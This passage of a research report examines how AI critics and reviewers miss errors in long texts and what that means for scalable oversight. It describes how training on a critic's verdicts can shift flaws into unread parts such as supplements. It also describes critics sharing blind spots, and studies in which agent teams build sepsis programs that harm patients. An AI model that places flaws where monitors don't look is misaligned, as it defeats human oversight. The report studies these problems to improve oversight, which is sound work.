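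The true mix of error types is often unknown because nobody has found all the errors. Litvak suggests estimating it from a critic's detection rates. If a critic catches 10% of planted errors of one type, each real error of that type it finds would count as ten. The method fails for types that no system catches, which in that benchmark would include some omissions.

Tests on unedited papers can at least show whether a critic's objections are right. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. The same checker found 60.0% of 90 planted errors, which gives an estimate of its recall.

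### Unread or not understood

A missed error doesn't prove that the critic didn't use the passage. The critic may have used it without recognising the mistake, or recognised the mistake and left it out of the review. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* gives several examples of misses that better reading alone wouldn't have prevented.

The instructions made a large difference. On the same machine-learning papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1% of errors when asked in one sentence for a referee report, and 51.1% when given 978 lines of instructions on what to check. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers in a single call and 91% as a coding agent that could run calculations. Confirming some citation errors required consulting the cited paper. Skepthical, which always did so, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while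 no other system found more than 26.7%. The coding agent could have downloaded the cited papers but never did.

A tester can separate these causes by giving the critic only the passages needed to recognise each error and asking it to check them. Smyth and colleagues did this before testing whether agents would find errors in large collections of files. Suppose a critic finds 60 of 100 errors when given full papers, and those 60 plus 25 more when given only the relevant passages. It was able to recognise those 25 errors but missed them in the full papers. It missed the other 15 even in the short passages, so they don't show how well it reads long texts. The short test should also include passages without errors, because asking a critic to check a single paragraph suggests that the paragraph contains one.

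If a graded score is consistently lower for the flawed copy than for the clean one, the critic used the passage even if it never named the problem. The wording of an objection can also help show this. He and colleagues required a critic to identify both the faulty sentence and the type of error. GPT-4o flagged a sentence that gave the scale of waste incineration in square metres per day, but called this a formatting error instead of a wrong unit. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded a miss, even though GPT-4o had found the right sentence.

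### When a critic recognises the test

If its input looks like a test, a critic may look harder for errors than it would in ordinary use. It might also find a planted error without checking the argument, by comparing the paper with the original. Teo and colleagues point out that a system with web access could do this, and a model trained on the original might notice the change from memory. Switching off web search prevents the online comparison. To keep the model from relying on memory, testers can use papers newer than its training data, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did. They also need to replace the papers regularly, because a published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models.

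Several errors in one paper may also make a test easier to recognise, or a blatant error may distract from a subtle one. The same study found no measurable effect of the severity of the other errors in a copy. It had no copies with only one error, so it couldn't test whether having other errors mattered.

The best safeguard is to make the test resemble normal work. A journal could plant one error in each of a few papers, mix them into its ordinary submissions along with clean copies of other papers, and give the critic its usual instructions. If recall is much higher when the instructions mention planted errors, the higher figure is a poor guide to everyday performance. Collecting enough cases this way takes longer. At one planted error per week, comparing two positions with 90 errors each would take about three and a half years, so most testers will have to combine a small realistic test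 with a larger artificial one.

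## Checking a finished critique against the text

An editor can check a single AI review by comparing each of its claims with the paper. This doesn't require a clean version of the paper, which editors usually lack, or running the critic again, which they may be unable to do. Checking by hand is slow because the passage that refutes a comment may be anywhere in the paper, but programs can do part of the work.

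### Splitting a comment into premises

PremiseCheck, which Song and colleagues released in October 2026, estimates whether a review comment is factually right about a paper. It combines GPT-5.5 with Jev, a decision model. A decision model writes no text and only returns the probability that a statement holds for a document. One comment in the researchers' test complained that a paper's motivation was unclear. An expert had marked this as a factual error, because the paper does give a motivation. PremiseCheck processed the comment in four steps:

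1. GPT-5.5 received the comment without the paper and rewrote it as two premises. The second was that the paper does not make its motivation clear.
2. Jev decided whether the paper alone could settle each premise, and found that it could settle the second. Jev would have judged a premise such as "this method is a standard baseline" by general knowledge instead.
3. Jev received the paper and gave the second premise a 4% probability of being true.
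4. The program gave the whole comment the score of its lowest premise, 0.04.

The rewriting matters because many comments only imply their main claim. Another reviewer wrongly implied that a paper had not tested other large models such as OPT and GPT-3. Jev gave the whole comment a 62% chance of being correct. After GPT-5.5 spelled out the comment's premises, Jev gave one of them a 7% chance.

The program takes the lowest score because one false premise is enough to make a comment wrong, but each additional premise gives the checker another chance to raise a false alarm. Song and colleagues tried replacing Jev with MiniCheck-7B, a small fact-checking model. MiniCheck gave a probability below 0.3 to 25.5% of the premises that didn't claim an omission, compared with 11.2% for Jev. Comments averaged 3.3 premises, so if the scores were independent, about 62% of comments would have at least one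 premise below 0.3 with MiniCheck and 32% with Jev. MiniCheck's ranking of comments was only slightly better than guessing.

### Accuracy and cost

The researchers tested PremiseCheck on ReviewFact, their collection of 9,267 comments on 217 papers, with labels based on experts' judgments. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen comment with a factual error gets a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

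| System | Language processing | Machine learning | Natural sciences | Cost per 1,000 language-processing comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the whole paper | 63.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 | $21.70 |
| Jev alone | 49.9 | 61.2 | 58.7 | $0.50 |
| PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 63.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 | $11.10 |
| PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 63.1 | 63.7 | 66.0 | $5.30 |

PremiseCheck costs less because only Jev reads the paper. The machine-learning and natural-science comments include only 46 and 65 errors, respectively, so differences of a few points in either set could easily be due to chance.

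These savings apply when the program checks each comment separately, such as while a reviewer is still writing. An editor with a finished review can have GPT-5.5 read the paper once and check every comment in the same call. GPT-5.5 without reasoning reached an AUROC of 67.8 this way on the language-processing reviews, for about $1.70 per 1,000 comments. PremiseCheck reached 69.0 when it also processed whole reviews and asked Jev each question in 16 wordings, but it cost more than twice as much. Combining the two rankings gave an AUROC of 71.5.

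An AUROC in the sixties is of limited use when errors are rare. In language processing, 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error. Among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck ranked most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample, so roughly 10 to 14 of every 100 flagged comments contained one. These flags would catch only 10 to 15% of all the errors. In the natural sciences, where 2.5% of comments contained an error, the same ratio would mean five to eight errors per 100 flags.

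Deleting flagged comments automatically would remove mostly sound criticism, but each flag names the premise that looks false, so a person has only one claim to check. When PremiseCheck ranks the comments in whole reviews, an editor who reads the three most suspicious ones on each paper finds an error in 40% of the papers that have one. With GPT-5.5's ranking, the figure is 29%. GPT-5.5's AUROC was almost as high, but AUROC measures the whole ranking, not just the top few comments that an editor with little time would read.

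### Checking absence claims

False absence claims are somewhat easier to catch than other misreadings, probably because a single passage can refute them. With the 16 wordings, PremiseCheck's AUROC was 69.9 for false absence claims and 62.7 for misunderstandings.

The wording of the question also matters. A paper may offer little support for a true claim that it omits something, because papers rarely list what they leave out. Song and colleagues found that asking whether the paper supports a premise penalises premises the paper doesn't mention. Asking whether the paper contradicts the premise avoids this. Eight wordings of the contradiction question raised AUROC on the language-processing reviews from 63.1 to 67.6, while eight wordings of the support question made no difference.

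The checker can also miss text, because Jev receives at most 24,000 tokens of each paper. If the passage that refutes a false absence claim comes after the cut-off, Jev finds no contradiction and the claim passes. This seems to have been rare in ReviewFact, where the median paper in every field had fewer than 15,000 tokens. Three annotators examined 164 of PremiseCheck's failures and attributed none to the cut-off. In 18 cases the evidence was outside the paper's text, and in 24 Jev misjudged a clear premise. The same limit would cut off much more of a book or a large code repository.

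GPT-5.5 also changed the reviewer's meaning in the rewriting step, which caused 40 of the 85 false alarms in the sample. In one, the reviewer was probably describing another paper, but GPT-5.5 attributed the description to the paper under review, which made a correct comment look false.

A checker that searches the whole text can miss that something is absent from the place where it belongs, as with the medical notes that restated a missing fact elsewhere. In another case, a reviewer correctly noted that a paper's first section didn't cite CLIP, a model that links images and text. Jev gave this premise only a 4% chance of being true, probably because a later section does cite CLIP.

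### Matching quotations

A simpler check is to require a quotation for each criticism and have a program search for it in the source. An exact match shows that the quoted words are in the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested what else a match shows. They gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and asked them to answer 222 questions, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Their program accepted quotations that matched the source exactly, differed only in details such as capital letters or symbols, or had an ellipsis in the middle.

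Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed, and 98.0% of its claims had one. But an AI judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. The judge's verdicts mostly agreed with those of two of the researchers. In one answer, Claude recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, and the quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

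Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had received. When another model searched those sections for it, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Both missing and matching quotations are therefore weak evidence of whether a model used the rest of the source. These models were answering questions, and a model writing a critique may quote differently.

A program is safer than a language model for matching a critique's quotations to the text. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect false legal citations. In the hard cases, the researchers had changed the cited page to another page of the same court case, so the subject still seemed right. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of these. In 92% of the missed cases that included a quotation, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page, so a simple text search would have found the mismatch.

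Exact matching rejects some accurate quotations because of line breaks or badly converted symbols. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes an AI system for judging how new a paper's contributions are, uses approximate matching instead. Its similarity score is twice the number of matching tokens, divided by the combined length of the two texts in tokens. Suppose a quotation omits the word "not", which is one token, from a 20-token sentence. The similarity is 2 × 19/39, or 0.97, even though the meaning is reversed. Approximate matches therefore need a second check for small words and numbers.

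If OpenNovelty's system judges that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty but can't verify a quotation from that paper, it automatically withdraws the judgment. The rule works because a paper that refutes the claim must contain something to quote. It would throw out true absence claims along with false ones, since no sentence in a paper shows that a control experiment is missing. Quoting the nearest related passage doesn't solve this, as the air-quality review showed. Listing the terms the critic searched for and the sections it checked would be more useful, because an editor could then look for gaps in the search.

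### Logs of what an agent opened

When a critic works as an agent, the software can log which files and lines its tools return. If a passage is in neither the log nor the agent's instructions, it was never in the context window. Even if a passage is in the log, a summary may have replaced it before the agent wrote its critique.

A log of what a critic read can help an editor find some false claims that something is missing, and suggest why the critic made them. Suppose a critic says that a program never checks passwords, but the log shows that the critic didn't open the file that handles logins. The editor can check that file first. If it contains the password check, the critic probably made the mistake because it never received the relevant code. The log has to include search results and the output of other commands, since an agent can read part of a file without opening it directly.

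*ContextBench* (2026) used such logs to study coding agents fixing bugs. Experts marked the code an agent would need for each of 1,136 tasks. In one failed repair, the agent had retrieved two functions of a component but not the one that sets it up. The agent then passed the component the wrong kind of input, and 26 tests failed. The log helped the researchers trace the faulty repair to the code the agent hadn't retrieved.

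The researchers also asked each agent to list the code it considered essential before submitting its repair. They then calculated how much of the necessary code the agent had seen but left off its list:

drop = 1 − (necessary code on the final list) / (necessary code the agent had seen)

An agent that had seen 100 necessary lines and listed 80 would have a drop of 0.2. The average drop was 0.179 for GPT-5, 0.196 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.431 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.435 for Devstral 2. So even when a log records that an agent received the right code, the agent may not treat it as important. But the list is the agent's own account, so it may omit lines that influenced the repair and include lines that had no effect. To find out whether the agent used a line, a tester would have to change that line and run the agent again.

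### Attention maps

Attention weights may not reliably show which passages a critic used. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often didn't correlate with another measure of how important each word was to a prediction. They also found that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They argued that attention might still be informative, because the alternative weights did badly on one of their tests. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that this debate mostly concerned models that classify text, so the results may not carry over to models that write critiques.

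In the more recent *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found a similar problem with another way of assigning credit inside a model. They scored each component of an AI judge by its direct contribution to the verdict, then switched components off to measure their actual effect. Across 41 judges, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31, partly because 82% of the effect reached the verdict indirectly, through other components. An attention map has the same weakness because it leaves out what later layers do.

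### Probes of a judge's activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If a judge picks the worse of two answers but a probe can identify the better one from the judge's activations, the judge must have taken in information that distinguishes them, and the failure came later, in how it reached or expressed its verdict. If the probe fails too, the judge may not have taken in the difference, or the activations may represent it in a form the probe can't detect.

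Mukherjee and Sitaram studied 64 judges and reward models whose parameters anyone can download. Their main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of paired answers in which the one that looks better is worse. The verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes of the same judges matched them 84.6% of the time.

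Much of that gap could come from length. Always choosing the shorter answer gives about 80% accuracy on this test, and a probe trained on the test's labels can learn the same rule. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features from the activations, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 50.7%, so the activations did contain useful information beyond the measured surface features. The 68.6% accuracy is better evidence of this than the 84.6% measured before those features were removed.

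The gain from probing varied widely across the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Classifier using only length | Judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
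| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The largest gains came on two of the benchmarks where length predicts the human label well. On JudgeBench, where length is almost useless as a predictor, the probes did no better than the verdicts. They also did no better on two tests where judges scored one answer at a time. Many wrong verdicts may therefore come from judges that lack the necessary information, or represent it in a way these probes can't detect.

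Even a successful probe doesn't show that the judge worked out the right answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can recover the preference from the activations, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the recovered information to decide. They showed the first two but not the third. A probe is trained on human labels, so it may combine information that the judge never combined.

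Probes can still help people decide which verdicts to check. On LLMBar, a probe's confidence was a good guide to whether its answer was right, while the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. But each probe needs human labels from material like the text it will assess, and one trained on LLMBar did badly on RewardBench 2. Probes also need access to the model's activations, so a journal that uses a closed model through its public interface can't run one, although the model's developer could.

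LLMBar's answers are short, but there is some evidence of a similar gap in long texts. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) found that probes could locate the relevant information in a long input, even though the models often failed to use it in their answers. However, a model can encode where a fact is without understanding it, and the models tested are now old. A closer test for critics would be to train probes on long papers with planted errors and on the same papers without them, then check whether the probes detect errors that the critiques don't mention.

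## What partial reading does to oversight based on critique

Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise AI work that people can't fully check, often with help from other AI systems. An AI critic can point out problems to a person, who then judges the work, or its verdict can serve directly as a training signal. Partial reading weakens both uses. If the critic doesn't use part of the work, a person who relies on it may never look at that part, and training may not correct the flaws there.

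### Self-critique and CriticGPT

The case for AI critique assumes that checking an objection is easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in code, which is easier to verify than to find. The assumption is weaker when the critique claims that something is missing, because the person has no line to check.

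Saunders and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, asked people to find faults in summaries of passages of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. Some summaries contained a misleading flaw that their writers had planted. People who received critiques from a model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them, with a standard error of 5 points on each figure. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of objections valid with help (71%) as without (73%). People were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and most of the objections in the assisted group came from the model's list. The benefit therefore depended partly on the model using text that people might have skipped.

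The model also seemed to recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models.

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic of code based on GPT-4 (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and wrote down what they had changed. The contractors then rated several critiques of the edited code. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

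CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

The longer a critique was, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, but also to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the length by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

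reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more of the bugs but also make more false claims. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing each setting would have meant repeating the whole training process. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones.

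CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewing the answer with the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The comparison probably favours CriticGPT, since the 24% appears to cover only answers it had reported a problem in.

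The study assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, since revising an answer in response to a critic that lacks the source can make the answer worse. The code was short, with no other files to open, so the study doesn't show how well CriticGPT would choose what to read in a large project.

### What AI code reviewers receive

Code reviewers now have to choose how much of the code to read. A programmer usually submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a larger collection of code called a repository. An AI reviewer may receive only the changed lines or have access to the whole repository.

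In December 2025, OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the repository and run code. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. The company had accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers tend to ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

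Anthropic's reviewer also has access to the repository. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents examine the change in the context of the full codebase, each looking for a different kind of problem, and a further step checks their findings. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they may have left some wrong findings unmarked. Neither figure measures the share of real problems that the system finds.

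Even a whole repository can give a reviewer too little context. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning during a session. The bug passed several human and automated reviews, as well as the company's tests. When Anthropic later ran its reviewer on the faulty changes again, with all the repositories needed for complete context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic then began adding support for extra repositories. This is only one case, and Opus 4.7 might have found the bug without the extra code. Opus 4.6's failure shows that supplying the necessary text isn't always enough.

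More text can also make a model a worse reviewer. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests. Given only the changes, the models found 15 to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse with a 2,500-token prompt containing extra context than with a 2,000-token prompt containing the changes and a summary. Kumar suggests that long inputs spread attention too thinly, but 500 more tokens seems too small an increase for length alone to explain much of the drop. The kind of material added may matter more.

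Context helped OpenAI's reviewer but hurt Kumar's models, perhaps because the reviewer could look for what it needed while the models received a fixed selection. *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes a similar problem with automatic search. When the search returned irrelevant code, models reliably caught only issues visible in the changed lines, such as spelling and style. A reviewer in that position can still make many correct comments without checking how the change affects the rest of the program.

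### How many flawed outputs a critic lets through

The effect of low recall is easy to calculate in a simple model. As an illustration, suppose that a share p of outputs is flawed and a critic catches a share d of the flawed ones. It never rejects a sound output, and people accept everything it doesn't reject. The flawed share among accepted outputs is then

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p = 0.3, 30 of every 100 outputs are flawed. A critic with d = 0.6 rejects 18 of them, leaving 12 flawed outputs among the 82 accepted, or 15%. A critic with d = 0.1 rejects only three, leaving 27 among 97, or 28%, which is hardly better than the 30% with no critic.

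False alarms increase the share of accepted outputs that are flawed. If the critic with d = 0.6 also rejects 20% of the sound outputs, 12 of the 68 accepted outputs (18%) are flawed. If it rejects sound outputs as often as flawed ones, the flawed share stays at 30%.

Measured recall can be a poor estimate of d because recall varies within a document. Suppose a critic catches 90% of flaws in the main text of a paper and 10% of those in the supplement. A test with five planted errors in the main text for every three in the supplement will give an average recall of 60%. The table shows what happens when real flaws are distributed differently, assuming 30% of papers have exactly one flaw and the rest have none.

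| Share of real flaws in the supplement | Actual recall | Flawed share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5%, as in the test | 60% | 15% |
| 60% | 42% | 20% |
| 80% | 26% | 24% |
| 100% | 10% | 28% |

The critic is the same in every row. The 60% result was accurate for the test, but it is six times the critic's recall in the last row.

### How selection moves flaws to unread parts

Flaws can become concentrated in the supplement even if nobody deliberately puts them there. Suppose 15% of a model's papers initially have a flaw in the main text and another 15% have one in the supplement. The critic rejects 90% of the papers with flaws in the main text and 10% of those with flaws in the supplement. Then 90% of the flawed papers it accepts have their flaw in the supplement.

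Suppose a developer trains the model on the accepted papers, and it learns to produce flaws exactly as often as they appear in those papers. Repeating the process with the same critic gives the following results.

| Model | Flawed papers | Papers the critic rejects | Critic's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| After one round | 17.6% | 3.2% | 18% |
| After two rounds | 14.9% | 1.6% | 11% |

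Training halves the share of flawed papers. But the rejection rate falls by almost 90%, so a developer who judged progress by that rate would greatly overestimate the model's improvement. The critic's recall drops from 50% to 11%, although the critic hasn't changed.

Choosing the best of several drafts has a similar effect without any training. If someone generates ten papers and keeps the one that draws the fewest objections, this selects against flaws in the main text but does little to filter out flaws in the supplement.

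Training on the critic's score can leave unnoticed flaws in place. If papers with longer supplements receive fewer objections, training will also favour moving material into the supplement, even if the model has no aim of avoiding oversight.

CriticGPT's training data shows what happens when people deliberately select against a critic. Contractors were told to check that an existing critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critic and the research team. Hard examples help train a better critic, but in ordinary model training, the same kind of selection would leave flaws that are harder to catch.

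As a precaution, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI use one checker to train the code-writing model and give people a separately trained reviewer. The training checker is meant to catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. If OpenAI used the same checker for both, the code-writing model could learn habits that get its code past the checker but make later review harder. But the separation is incomplete, because the code writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model trained for different tasks.

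OpenAI also checks whether its model is learning to avoid its own reviewer. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the model, compared with 53% for human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective, but acknowledge that they have no direct measurement. The percentages measure how useful the comments are, but a flaw the reviewer misses produces no comment, so both percentages could stay the same if flaws moved to places the reviewer didn't check.

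Another of their tests comes closer to measuring recall. The researchers reran the reviewer with different amounts of reasoning on code with known issues. It found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in model-written code, and its recall fell faster on model-written code as they cut the reasoning. But all the issues came from comments that an earlier reviewer had made and people had confirmed, so the test provides little evidence about problems that both the earlier reviewer and the people had missed.

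### Critics that miss the same things

A second critic can catch some of what the first one misses, but the gain depends on how much their misses overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If critics miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the flaws, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

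where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if two equally good critics miss exactly the same flaws. In the illustration with 30% of outputs flawed, suppose two critics each miss 40% of flaws and people reject an output if either critic objects.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws both critics miss | Flawed share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
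| 0 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% |

Two critics' misses can be highly correlated even if the critics work separately. Suppose each catches 90% of flaws in the main text and 10% in the supplement, and their misses are independent within each part. With the mix of errors from the earlier test, both critics miss the same 31% of flaws, a correlation of about 0.6. If every flaw is in the supplement, adding the second critic raises recall only from 10% to 19%.

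Using models from different developers may reduce shared errors without eliminating them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but also among accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same link between accuracy and similar errors, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. One possible explanation is that some wrong answers are nearly right, so stronger models tend to choose the same ones.

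Gorbett and colleagues tested the remedy on 15 open models that judged short factual claims. They used probes to read the models' judgments from their activations, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family, so a more diverse pair can be worse if one of its models makes more mistakes.

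These were judgments of fixed claims, so they don't show how often critics overlook the same paragraph of a long paper. The overlap between AI reviewers' comments described earlier suggests that they may also focus on similar parts of a paper. Larger groups of critics offer limited help when their members make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much independent information as two.

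Giving critics different tasks is another way to diversify them. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company uses several reviewing agents with narrow tasks, partly because they "do not share biases and blindspots". He gives no data. An agent looking for security holes will probably open different files from one looking for performance problems, which should reduce overlap. But if both run on the same model, both may misunderstand an unusual library. And if no agent is assigned to look for missing tests, adding agents for other tasks won't fix that. Similarly, pooling eleven systems in Litvak's planted-error test still left some omissions uncaught.

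### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

When agents divide work, each may check its own part and leave the whole to others. Psychologists call a similar effect in people diffusion of responsibility. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents could behave less ethically than single agents running the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

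In the main experiment, agents built a program that decided whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which each wrote one part.

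Programs from teams caught fewer sepsis cases. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task is a poor guide to the gap on another.

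Srinivasan and colleagues then had a model examine the agents' records. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data. They were also less likely to discover that it harmed patients and, when they did discover the harm, less likely to try to fix it. For each arrangement, the next table shows the share of sepsis cases caught minus the ordinary team's share, in percentage points averaged across models. The last column shows the difference that remains after adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

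| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one programmer who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. The document increased the number of sepsis cases caught without making agents test more, apparently by making their individual decisions more cautious. Using both the lead and the document worked most reliably.

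None of the forms of review that the researchers tried reliably brought sepsis teams up to the level of single agents. They tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, and no part could be finished without approval. In some runs, they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Approving every part evidently doesn't replace making one agent responsible for testing the whole.

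The evidence for this explanation is weaker on the news task, where testing, discovery and fixes consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The adjustment is also correlational, so something else may have caused both the lack of testing and the poor results. The model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. All the agents were Claude models, and they mainly had to build a program rather than criticise a long text.

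Still, the result is relevant to critics that divide up a document. Smyth and colleagues found that delegation can improve coverage, but it can still leave no critic responsible for how the parts fit together. It might help to make one critic responsible for the whole text and let it reopen any part, but Srinivasan and colleagues tested this kind of role only in teams that were producing work.

### How a critique changes what people read

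A detailed critique can give the impression that the critic examined everything with the same care. If the critic identifies a wrong unit on page 3 and a faulty comparison on page 7, those comments are not evidence about pages 8 to 40, but a reader may assume that those pages contain nothing worse.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI review affects programmers. Twenty-nine people wrote 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They started a third of the reviews without help, a third with a GPT-4 review, and a third with a review that correctly listed all the planted problems. The researchers presented this last kind of review as AI-written.

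Reviewers who started with GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it had raised and mostly stayed near the lines it had commented on. Their reviews together covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unassisted reviews. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% on average, so the reviewers who started with them added little. If they had searched as widely as the unassisted group, they would probably have found more.

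The AI reviews didn't save time either. Even with the complete list, people needed time to understand each comment and check it against the code. The reviews also didn't make people more confident, so it isn't clear that they stopped searching because they believed the AI had checked everything. They may have spent their effort on the comments they were given. GPT-4 is an old model, and a better one would find more of the problems, but the experiment suggests that people may not find the ones it misses.

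Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have written their own. Programmers may not like this. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar tried one tool that gave them a review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred getting the review first, but the preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

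The content of the assistance matters too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right on 80.6%. But of the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people judged 71.3% correctly and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

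The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and by then the kinds of help that pushed people towards a verdict were lowering their accuracy.

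*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also examined questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, human accuracy did not change significantly, but people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People are therefore an unreliable check on the AI when its confidence is low, which is when a check is most needed.

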